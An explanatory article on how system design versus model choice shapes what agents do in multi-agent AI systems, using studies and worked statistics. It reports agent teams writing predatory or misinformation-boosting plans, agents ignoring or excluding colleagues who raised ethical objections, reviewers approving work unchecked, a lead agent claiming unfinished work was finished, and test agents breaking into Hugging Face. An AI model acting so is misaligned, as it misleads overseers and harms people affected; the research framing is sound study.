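# How far system design determines what individual agents do in multi-agent AI systems

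## Agents, systems and what "determine" means

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a shared task or act in a shared environment. Companies build such systems to divide large jobs and run the parts side by side. What each agent does depends partly on its trained network and partly on its surroundings, such as the job it has and the other agents it can reach. The surroundings can matter a good deal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents followed standards of conduct less closely than single agents did. The role of surroundings is also in question in the July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Saying that the system or the model "determined" what such agents did can mean several things, and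 each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

### A manager and three workers

Suppose a retailer wants to win back customers who have stopped buying. It sets up four agents. A manager agent receives the request, splits it up and hands out the parts. One worker pulls names from the customer database, another writes the offer, and a third sends the emails. The retailer strictly forbids emailing anyone who has opted out of marketing.

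A *model* is the trained network that produces an agent's outputs. An *agent* is one running instance of a model, with its own instructions, memory and tools. All four agents can run on one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that copies of software cost very little, so developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. If the manager and the sending worker share a model and still behave differently, the difference must come from what each of them sees and can do, or from chance.

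*System design* is everything fixed outside the model. In the example, it includes the environment the four agents share (the database and the mail server) and how work is divided among them. It also includes the *communication structure*, which is who can message or observe whom. The workers can write to the manager but not to one another. Goals and rewards are also part of system design. If the retailer scores the sending worker by the number of emails that go out, the worker has an *incentive*, meaning a payoff, score or assigned goal that makes one action better for it than another.

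Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put most of this into symbols. They write an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E the shared environment, C the communication structure and Ω the policy for coordinating the agents, for example whether a manager can overrule a worker. Each agent in turn has a model, a set of possible actions, a memory and a decision function. The decision function takes the history of what the agent has done and observed so far, and returns its next action. The environment responds, the response goes into the history, and the cycle repeats. The model does the work inside the decision function, but the task, the tools and the messages from other agents all come from outside it. (The definition has no separate term for rewards, so an account of incentives has to add one.)

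Even a lone agent has a system around it. Programmers call the program that gives a model its tools, prompts and retries a *scaffold*. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, shows how much scaffolds differ. Aider gives its model no tools, while SWE-agent provides 35. Scaffolds also differ in whether they pass the model its full history or condense it, and in whether a human user or the model directs each step. Many of the most careful attempts to separate a model's effects from those of its surroundings concern scaffolds of this kind, because public benchmarks supply the data.

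### Three claims in one verb

The claim that design determines what agents do may mean that the design *predicts* their behaviour. Kim and colleagues tested this across 260 configurations, combining nine models with five architectures, one of which was a single agent. Their regression used measured properties of the coordination, the models and the tasks. It identified the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but explained only about 37% of the variance in performance. It was therefore better at predicting which architecture would do best than how well each would do.

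One thing can predict another without influencing it. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a barometer. The barometer's reading predicts a storm because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand will not cause one. Similarly, if the retailer gives its best model to the teams with managers and a cheap model to the rest, the presence of a manager will predict good work even if the managers contribute nothing.

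Real data have this flaw too. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that coding agents try to fix. Of the 111 models in the data, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, so for most of the runs, a good score could be due to either the model or the scaffold.

The claim that *changing the design changes behaviour* is stronger. Testing it requires an *intervention*, in which someone changes one factor and holds the others fixed to see what that factor causes. The encyclopedia entry describes the ideal intervention as "surgical", meaning that it can affect the outcome only through the factor in question. A drug trial fails this standard if patients recover because taking any pill cheers them up. Experiments on agents often fail it because of differences in computing power. Adding a manager usually adds computation, which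 may improve the work by itself. Kim and colleagues therefore gave all five architectures the same task prompts and tools, and matched their computing budgets. They note that earlier comparisons often let these vary with the architecture.

The strongest claim is that the design removes all options but one. Economists call a version of this single-exit modelling. Langlois (2016), in *Rationality in economics*, gives the example of a sports stadium, where a spectator could leave by any exit but the layout will lead a typical, reasonable person to the one nearest their seat. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that much of social science could work this way, because knowing the situation largely makes up for not knowing the person's psychology.

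System design largely, but not entirely, determines what an agent does. The stadium example assumes that the spectator wants to leave and knows where the exits are. Likewise, the retailer's scoring rule leaves the sending worker with one sensible course only if the worker's model gives weight to scores. Software can constrain behavior more firmly than a stadium can, because a deployer can remove options entirely. If a worker has no access to the mail server, the design alone determines that it sends no emails, whatever model it runs on.

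Most designs fall well short of this. A change that raises rule-breaking from 5% to 45% of runs has a large causal effect, but the agent still follows the rule in 55% of runs.

### Two experiments

It helps to write behaviour as a function of three things:

Y = f(M, S, ε)

Y is what the agent does, M is the model, S is the system design and ε is chance. The chance term is needed because the same model in the same system can act differently from one run to the next. Models usually generate text by random sampling, and small early differences can change the course of a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) studies only this term, comparing results from repeated runs across several models and two scaffolds. A statement such as "this agent breaks the rule 5% of the time" describes M and S together, averaged over chance.

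The formula suggests two basic experiments. One keeps the model fixed and varies the system. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an example from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Three models were run in four scaffolds on the same 15 retail tasks, with only one setting changed between runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 0.667 of the tasks in one scaffold and 0.400 in another. With one attempt at each task, that is a difference of only four tasks.

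The other experiment keeps the system fixed and varies the model. The SWE-bench data include 39 runs in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold that serves as a fixed reference, so differences among those runs cannot come from the scaffold family. If a model shows the same tendency across several systems, researchers have grounds to call that tendency a *disposition*.

Neither experiment is enough alone. In the τ-bench runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 were one task apart in the plainest scaffold, but the gap tripled in a scaffold that adds worked examples. The measured effect of model choice therefore depended on which scaffold was used. The solution is to combine the two experiments by running every model in every system.

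### Why no single number answers the question

Suppose the retailer does this with two models and two systems. In system 1, the manager forwards the whole request to each worker, including the rule about customers who have opted out. In system 2, it forwards only each worker's part. The opt-out is still visible in the customer's record, but the worker has to look for it. The rates of rule-breaking below are invented.

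| | System 1 | System 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Average | 5% | 27.5% | 16.25% |

The usual way to separate the effects of system and model is analysis of variance, which splits up the spread of the four rates around their overall average of 16.25. The two system averages each lie 11.25 points from it, and 11.25 squared is about 127. The two model averages each lie 8.75 points away, which gives about 77. Adding these two effects to the overall average still leaves each cell off by 8.75 points in one direction or the other, which gives another 77. This remainder is the *interaction*, which arises because moving to system 2 lowers the rate by 40 points with model A but only 5 with model B. The total is about 280, of which the system accounts for 45%, the model 27% and the interaction 27%.

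The system's 45% share applies only to this table. If the retailer had tested only model A, the system's share of the variation would have been 100%. If it had tested both models only in system 2, the system's share would have been 0% and the model's 100%. In system 1 alone, the two models would have looked identical, leaving no variation to divide. The share also changes if the retailer tests every combination but uses the models unequally. If nine in ten of its agents run on model B, then with the same four rates the system accounts for about 25% of the variation, and the model and the interaction for about 38% each.

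The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this argument about genes and environments in 1974. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, reprint), he calls the analysis of variance a "local analysis" because its result depends on which genotypes and environments happen to be in the population. He proposed studying the *norm of reaction* instead, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The retailer's four rates are such a table, and they include all the information that the percentages omit.

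The same thing happens with real agents. Across all 166 SWE-bench runs, Bulut attributes 53% of the variance in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing. In only the 35 runs where models and scaffolds properly cross, the model's share rises to 81%, while the scaffold's falls to 14% and the pairing's to 5%. These later figures are still imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% for the scaffold's share. They also concern skill at fixing software, and the variance in a tendency to break rules may divide quite differently.

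The statistical method adds its own uncertainty. When each pairing of model and scaffold has only one run, the pairing's share mixes true interaction with chance, and only repeated runs can separate them. Leaving the pairing term out of Bulut's analysis raises the scaffold's share from 14% to 19% on the same data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) makes the general point that a split of agents' success between model and scaffold is "not uniquely determined", because it depends on assumptions about which factors interact. The researchers fitted eight versions of the statistical model and chose among them by how well they predicted.

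A small share of the variation can also hide large effects on individual models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. One scaffold, map-reduce, works much like the retailer's manager. It splits a question into sub-questions, gives each to a worker that sees nothing else, and merges the answers. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's overall safety score fell by 15.5 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 0.8.

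On the benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks, Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse under map-reduce and Meta's Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. The average change across the models was 0.4 points. Most of the workers never received the multiple-choice options that came with the question, so part of the change may reflect a different test rather than different behavior. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.5% would conclude that scaffolds hardly matter, which would be wrong for Opus 4.6 under map-reduce.

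The philosopher Robert Northcott defines the strength of a cause as the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, under the same background conditions. *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008) gives the example of a farmer whose plants vary in height far more with fertilizer than with breed. An analysis of variance gives fertilizer a score of 5,400 and breed a score of 150. But if the farmer can afford only a slight improvement in fertilizer or a complete change of breed, the fertilizer adds 3 units of height and the breed adds 5, so changing the breed is the better choice.

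For a retailer with model A in system 2, it is useful to know that moving to system 1 would cut rule-breaking by 40 points and that switching to model B would cut it by 35. These figures are not shares of a total, since they add up to 75 points and there were only 45 to remove. Many of the violations need both a model that does not look for the opt-out and a system that does not mention it, so either change would prevent them. Lewontin compares such cases to a wall for which one man mixes the mortar and another lays the bricks, where it would be absurd to measure their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Northcott thinks that one can still assign responsibility in a single case if one names the alternative, but agrees with Lewontin that no single division is the correct one.

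### Where a role prompt belongs

The split between M and S assumes that one can tell them apart, but role prompts, which are common, make this harder. A role prompt is text that assigns an agent an identity, such as "you are a careful compliance officer". The designer writes it, like the rest of the system, but the agent carries it through every step of its work, and in that respect it resembles a character trait.

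Experiments support both views. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes characters built identically except for their persona text, so that the researchers can trace differences in behaviour to that text. Asked how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, two characters sounded very different but gave much the same advice. The researchers suggest that the core of the advice came from the shared model and the periphery from the persona. The effect of a role prompt also varies with the model. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), researchers asked models to answer as ordinary computer users would. Replacing a purely demographic persona with one primed for the scenario raised GPT-4.1's score by 7.4 points but lowered the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini's by 6.6.

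The simplest rule is to count as system design whatever the deployer fixes outside the trained network. The retailer's role prompts therefore belong to the system, even though each sits inside an agent. The instructions that the manager agent writes for its workers during the job do not, because they are the manager's behaviour, which its own model and the design produce together. For the workers, however, those instructions are part of the situation. The same goes for memories that an agent builds up as it works. The choice of model does not count as system design either, although the deployer makes it, and nor does any further training that alters the network.

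A drawback of this rule is that an effect of "system design" can come from either the architecture or the prompts. Gringras says that his experiment cannot separate a scaffold's architecture from the prompts inside it, so his estimates apply to the scaffold as a whole. To find out whether workers act differently because they have a manager or only because a sentence tells them they have one, a researcher has to vary the two separately.

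## Division of work and chain of command

When a job is split among several agents, each one sees and decides less of it. Researchers can test whether this alone changes how agents behave by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team running on the same model. Shen and colleagues did this with tasks in which the most profitable option is also harmful.

### One agent against a team

The study used two teams, a consultancy and a software team. In the consultancy, managers oversee the work, specialists each analyse one area, such as costs, and interns do single jobs, such as searching the web. The agents email one another on each turn, and a communication director writes the final proposal for the client. The ten consultancy tasks draw on major enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. In one, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans, and its data show that the most profitable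 customers are often poorer people who keep refinancing.

In the software team, a project manager split the job into tickets for coders, who approved one another's work. The team had two tasks. One was to build a news recommender that maximizes views, using a set of articles in which fake ones tend to get more views. The other was to build a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, so the cheapest policy leaves some patients with sepsis untreated.

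For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished code on new data and measured views and misinformation, or costs and missed cases. For the consultancy tasks, AI models graded each proposal from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics criteria were eight items adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, so the ethics score measures only how closely a proposal follows Anthropic's own standard.

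With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than the single agent on business and lower on ethics, averaged over 15 runs of each consultancy task and 50 runs of each software task. The difference was large on the loan task. Shen and colleagues report in their summary of the study that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers through low-income zip codes and planned documents that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

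Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the 1 to 7 ethics scale. Refusals, which single agents made more often and which scored 6.86 on average, account for about 22% of this gap. Without them, the gap was still 2.27 points, because single agents wrote less harmful proposals when they agreed to write one. The gap also appears within individual tasks, so it isn't just a result of the remaining proposals coming from milder tasks. For a plan to sell painkillers, for example, single agents scored 5.16 and teams 3.42.

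### How a constraint gets lost

Transcripts of the runs suggest that this happens because the manager divides the task and each worker then thinks about its own part. Workers tend to miss constraints that the manager does not write into their subtasks. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. A single agent, which saw the whole request, always reasoned about ethics explicitly. The map-reduce scaffold that Gringras tested lost information similarly, since most of its workers never received the answer options.

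One pair of runs on the news task shows the loss in the code itself. The single agent ranked articles by this formula:

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

An article that is certain to be false therefore loses 70% of its score. The team's code used a different one:

score = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

This puts the articles most likely to be false at the top. One agent had promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, and another had written the formula. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, against 20% of the single agent's, and the team's list drew 4.1 million views against 2.7 million. The formula may well be a mistake rather than a decision to put views before truth. Either way, the division of work helps to explain why it survived, because neither agent could see the other's part.

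Even when some agents noticed a problem, the team often carried on. Other agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and left the senders out of later emails. One member's refusal therefore doesn't stop a team from writing the proposal, as it would if that agent were working alone.

The rule for handling a refusal is part of the system design, and it can lead agents with the same individual tendencies to very different results. Suppose that each of five agents would refuse a request half the time, independently of the others. If any willing agent can carry on, the team will fail to produce a proposal only when all five refuse, about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If one refusal is enough to stop the project, the same team will stop it about 97% of the time. The real difference would be smaller, because agents that run on one model tend to refuse the same things.

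Agents trained to be helpful also accommodated each other. When one agent proposed an unethical strategy, the others tended to add caveats rather than reject it, so the final proposal included the strategy with caveats.

Shen and colleagues report that they tried simple review-based remedies and that these did not close the gap. One reason may be that reviewers in the software team, which had a built-in approval step, tended to run the existing tests and approve a ticket without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. In one run of the news task, a coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the request without mentioning the inconsistency. Shen and colleagues suggest that adding a reviewer may even make matters worse, because each agent can treat ethics as another's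 job (psychologists describe a similar diffusion of responsibility among people).

If constraints disappear because subtasks omit them, copying the constraints into every subtask should help. Shen and colleagues do not report such a test, which would be the most direct check on their explanation. So far, they base that explanation on reading transcripts.

### Other explanations for the gap

A team makes many more model calls than a single agent, so the gap could come from extra computation rather than from the division of work. More rounds of revision might turn a vague proposal into a specific one, and a specific plan to exploit borrowers is worse than a vague one. The researchers partly addressed this problem by giving the single coding agent more iterations, and by telling the single consultant the team's roles and asking it to simulate a discussion among them. But they do not report matching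 the total computation.

In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, single agents scored about 0.95 for ethics and teams scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85, whether they had two, four or eight agents. This is some evidence that computation did not cause the drop, because if it had, the largest teams should have scored clearly lower than the smallest. With the newer Opus 4.5, however, ethics scores did decline as teams grew, so computation may still be part of the cause.

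The AI graders could also have created some of the gap, for example by rewarding cautious language. Shen and colleagues averaged the marks of seven models from different developers and tried a grader without safety training. They also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, so polite wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. The human ratings confirm the gap, though it is somewhat smaller. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists.

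The business score needs more caution than the ethics score because its first criterion is whether a proposal addresses the client's problem "rather than pivoting to a different, easier, or more generic or ethical problem". A single agent that replaces predatory lending with financial education loses business points by definition, so part of the consultancy's trade-off between business and ethics is built into the scoring. The software tasks avoid this problem because the researchers measured views and costs directly, and the gap was smaller in those tasks.

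### The shape of the team and the choice of model

If dividing the work causes the problem, the way it is divided might also matter. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents. Some were hierarchies, some were flat, some passed messages through a central hub, and some had random connections. They also varied the mix of specialists and generalists, how densely the agents were connected, and the proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics.

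Most of this made little difference. Changes in connectivity barely affected scores, and hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both business and ethics scores. The proportion of agents told to ignore ethics had a clear effect, as expected, since those instructions concern ethics directly. Mixed teams never achieved the best available combinations of business and ethics scores, which came only from teams in which every agent had the normal instructions or every agent had the harmful ones.

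Going from one agent to several therefore mattered far more than how the agents were arranged. This fits the explanation that constraints get lost in the handover, because every arrangement gives agents narrow jobs. It also means that a designer cannot expect to fix the problem by rearranging the agents, at least in this consultancy. The study does not show what happens when information spreads differently, which other experiments on observation networks address.

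Changing the model had a much larger effect. The researchers compared Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent, using this equation:

score = β₁ × team + β₂ × newer model + β₃ × (team × newer model)

The first variable is 1 if the run used a team, and the second is 1 if it used the newer model; otherwise each is 0. The equation also adjusts for the task in the consultancy. β₁ is the effect of using a team with Opus 4.1, and β₂ is the effect of the newer model on a single agent. β₃, the interaction, is how much the team effect changes with the newer model. If the newer model simply made all agents more cautious, β₃ would be zero.

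With the newer model, Opus 4.5, the team's ethics penalty fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the 0 to 1 scale in the consultancy, and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. Single agents' ethics scores hardly changed on these two tasks, so the improvement was specific to teams. In the news task, both single agents and teams became more ethical, but the penalty stayed at 0.142. Better training of the individual model can therefore nearly remove the effect of the team on some tasks and leave it unchanged on others. Even in the consultancy, teams of Opus 4.5 agents occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

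Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models generally did not. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so its score had little room to fall in a team. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its teams less effective than its single agents. Claude's constitution is an odd standard for judging another company's models, so the researchers built a second grader from OpenAI's own published specification. Under that grader, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios, including by 1.4 points on the loan task. The study is good evidence that a team can behave worse than its members would alone, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

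### When dividing the work helps

Teams of agents would be rare if they only made things worse. Kim and colleagues measured success at the task rather than ethics, in their comparison of architectures with matched computing budgets. Besides the single agent, they tested four arrangements, which differ in communication structure and coordination policy:

- *Independent*: the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
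- *Centralized*: a manager hands out the work over several rounds and checks what comes back. The workers communicate only with the manager.
- *Decentralized*: there is no manager, and every agent debates with every other until they reach a consensus.
- *Hybrid*: a manager directs the work, but the workers can also exchange some messages.

The effects depended greatly on the task. The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each of the six benchmarks and how far above or below it two of the team designs scored.

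| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software fixes | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |

Decentralized teams did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, but individual results included gains and losses of more than 50%.

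Financial analysis is well suited to division because one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. The manager then combines their findings. Making an item in Minecraft is harder to divide usefully. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. The centralized team split these steps among three agents, although only the crafting needed an agent of its own. Every design had the same total computation budget, so the messages between the agents left less computation for the work itself.

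Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In the two benchmarks on software fixes and command-line jobs, this threshold correctly predicted the outcome for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark. But the estimate of this effect becomes uncertain once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The analysis still finds a clearly significant tendency for teams to do well on tasks where a single agent does well, but this is a much weaker claim. With so few benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of the single agent's success rate from that of how easily the task divides.

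### How errors spread

The study's most striking number is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, against 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralized ones. This does not mean that independent teams give 17 times as many wrong answers. The number estimates, from records of the agents' work, how much extra computation goes into failures of coordination. For wrong answers, the relevant measure is

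amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

Average success rates were 37.0% for independent teams and 46.6% for single agents, so their failure rates were 63.0% and 53.4%. Independent teams thus failed about 18% more often (0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18), which is a real but far smaller increase. They also could not correct errors, because the program that joined their answers did not even take a vote. A team of separate agents that voted might do better.

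Teams also differed in how often their agents failed to use information that had come up earlier in the task. Kim and colleagues found this error in 24.1% of cases in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralized ones and 8.3% in centralized ones. In the AI consultancy, by contrast, information was lost under a manager. Both results are possible because a manager can lose a constraint when it hands out the work and catch an omission when it collects the results. The managers in Kim and colleagues' experiment had the full task and checked answers to it, whereas no agent in the consultancy had the job of checking the proposal against the ethical constraint.

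More checking is not always better. Hybrid teams, which had both a manager and side conversations, misunderstood messages or lost track of the shared state in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams. They also needed 44 turns per task, while a single agent needed 7.

These measurements describe how the designs differ, but they add little to a forecast of how well a particular team will do. A regression using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variance in new configurations. Adding the single agent's success rate and all of the measured coordination properties, with their interactions, raised this to 37.3%.

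A later paper, *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026), found that adding agents can improve results. It tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents on command-line jobs. The work passed along a line of agents, and a tester could send it back for repair. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy rose from one agent to three and again from three to five. The largest teams did worse, partly because they ran out of time, and extra agents helped only if the model was capable enough. Costs rose roughly in line with the size of the system, so the teams had more computation than the single agent. That may explain why they did better than a single agent, while Kim and colleagues' centralized teams, which had a fixed budget, did worse on the same sort of task.

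### Which failures come from the design

Success rates do not show what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of failures called MAST, built from records of seven multi-agent frameworks with the help of six expert annotators. The later version of the study covers 1,642 records. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: problems of system design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. The second group includes cases where agents ignore what another agent has told them, as happened to the objectors in the consultancy. The reviewers' approval of tickets without a proper check would fall into the third.

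Cemri and colleagues conclude that failures often stem from system design and not only from the model's limits. The MAST labels alone are not enough to establish this, because they count an agent that disobeys its role as a system design failure, even though a model that follows instructions better might have obeyed the same role description.

The researchers also redesigned some systems, which is a better test. One was ChatDev, which imitates a software company and has agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer. Changing its workflow while keeping the same model raised its success rate by 9.4%, so the old workflow was responsible for some of the failures. Most of the difficulty remained, and the researchers concluded that simple fixes of this kind are not enough. The gain also doesn't rule out a large role for the model, since a better one might have rescued the old workflow,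 as Opus 4.5 rescued most of the consultancy teams.

If design shapes failures, different designs should fail in different ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from teams that had to estimate probabilities. In a team whose members criticised each other's answers, a correct minority view disappeared under pressure to agree. In a pipeline team, later agents gave a confident answer without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence. The researchers think it is feasible to predict such failures from a team's configuration alone. Their examples are individual cases, so they illustrate the idea more than test it.

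### Coding agents that avoided hard tasks

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reports on attempts by Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, to have hundreds of agents work on one large program. At first, all agents had equal status. They used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks, and a lock on the file kept two agents from claiming the same one. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents did about as much work as two or three.

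Removing the lock made the system sturdier, but the agents avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole. Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed the tasks without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin writes that this solved most of the coordination problems. In one test, the agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code.

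The incentives in the flat team help explain the agents' caution. Small changes are easier to finish than large ones and less likely to conflict with another agent's work. When a planner assigns a worker a hard task, the worker can no longer choose an easier one, so hard tasks can get done even if the agents are as cautious as before.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a version between the flat team and the final design, in which a single lead agent planned, handed out tasks, reviewed code, merged changes and judged whether the work was complete. The agent began to stop at random, do the work itself, refuse to create more than a few tasks and claim it had finished when it had not. Lin attributes this to giving one agent too many roles at once. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged all of the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

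In the final design, workers know nothing of the larger system, the same condition under which the consultancy's agents overlooked ethics. Cursor had a milder version of this problem. Its agents had instructions to build the browser from scratch but still used some ready-made libraries. The instructions for a later run named the forbidden libraries, which corrected the problem. The case suggests that agents can still follow an explicit constraint when work is divided among them, although a ban on certain libraries is much easier to state and check than a duty not to exploit borrowers.

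These accounts are weak evidence about causes, because Cursor changed its models and prompts at the same time as the structure, and Lin says that the prompts mattered more than either the models or the surrounding software. In a later test, which came closer to an intervention, Cursor gave an older and a newer version of its system the same model, Grok 4.5, and the same task, rebuilding the database program SQLite. The newer version reached 80% in four hours, while the older one got out of control and Cursor had to pause it before its second hour. The test shows that the system's design caused the difference, but the two versions differed in too many ways to tell which part of the design was responsible.

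## Goals, payoffs and rules

Game theory uses *payoffs*, meaning what each agent gets from each combination of choices, to predict choices such as the preference for small tasks in Cursor's flat team. Its only assumptions about the agents are that each one understands the situation and tries to get the highest payoff it can.

### A public-goods game

Suppose that ten agents hold 10 units of computing time each, and each agent can keep its units or put them into a common pool. The system doubles whatever is in the pool and shares it equally among all ten, including those that put in nothing. If an agent contributes c units and the total contribution is C, the agent ends up with

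payoff = 10 − c + 2C/10

If all ten agents contribute everything, each gets 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps its 10. If nine contribute and one does not, each agent receives 18 from the pool, so the free-rider, which also kept its 10, has 28 and the others have 18.

An agent gets back only 0.2 units for each unit it contributes, so contributing all 10 leaves it 8 units worse off. Keeping everything is therefore the best choice for an agent no matter what the others do, which makes it a *dominant strategy*. All ten agents keeping their units is also a *Nash equilibrium*, because none of them can do better by changing only its own choice. They end up with 10 units each, when they could have had 20 if all had contributed everything.

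A designer can change this prediction without changing the model. If the system fines an agent 9 units unless it contributes everything, contributing everything becomes the dominant strategy. The designer can also assign a different goal. Each contributed unit adds one unit to the group's total, so an agent that tries to maximise the total will contribute even without a fine.

The prediction is less definite when the same agents meet repeatedly. An agent may then contribute because the others would stop if it didn't, and both cooperation and free-riding can be equilibria. Agents in many markets meet repeatedly, so theory alone often can't predict what they will do.

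### Traders that bid at random

If a market's performance depends mostly on its rules, a well-designed market should perform well even with very unskilled traders. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested an extreme version of this idea by replacing human traders with programs that made random offers.

Their market was a *double auction*, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asks, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Each buyer has a private value for a unit of the good, and each seller has a private cost. If a buyer who values a unit at $120 buys it from a seller whose cost is $50, they gain $70 in total, and the price affects only how they split it. The market's *efficiency* is the total gain from trades as a share of the largest gain possible.

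*The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes one such market, with six buyers, six sellers and prices from $0 to $200. The traders were programs whose strategy took up one line of code. A buyer bid a random number between $0 and its value, and a seller asked for a random number between its cost and $200, so neither ever offered to trade at a loss. The programs had no memory and did not learn or look for a good price. Efficiency was about 99%, virtually the same as when students, mostly from a business school, traded under the same supply and demand. Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

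The random programs did well because the auction gives priority to higher bids and lower asks. A buyer who values a unit at $150 draws bids from a wider range than one who values it at $60, and so bids higher four times out of five. When two buyers have similar values, the one with the lower value wins more often, but less of the possible gain is lost. Sunder also describes a simplified market in which allocating the good at random can waste almost all of the possible gain. Making bids binding and giving priority to the highest bidder secures at least 75% of the gain on average, and letting sellers make offers too raises this to 81%.

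A rule that looks like a technicality can have a large effect. In the 1993 market, each trade cancelled all other bids and asks, so the remaining traders drew new random prices. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari simulated a similar market with 200 traders in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (2008) and found an average efficiency of 0.910. When they left old bids and asks in place, so that each trader drew only one price, efficiency fell to 0.497. The traders behaved in the same random way in both versions, so the rule change caused the whole difference.

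### What the random traders left out

Gode and Sunder also concluded that prices moved close to the equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers want to sell. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that this depends on the shape of supply and demand. *Market-Based Systems* (Cliff, 2008) explains that random offers produce a spread of prices whose average matches the equilibrium price only if the spread is symmetric around it. When supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price can be far from equilibrium.

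Cliff and Bruten then built traders that learn a little, by adjusting their profit margins after seeing other traders' offers and whether anyone accepted them. These traders came significantly closer to human results. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites two later analyses that dispute the critique, one that found an error in its mathematics and another that sided with Gode and Sunder.

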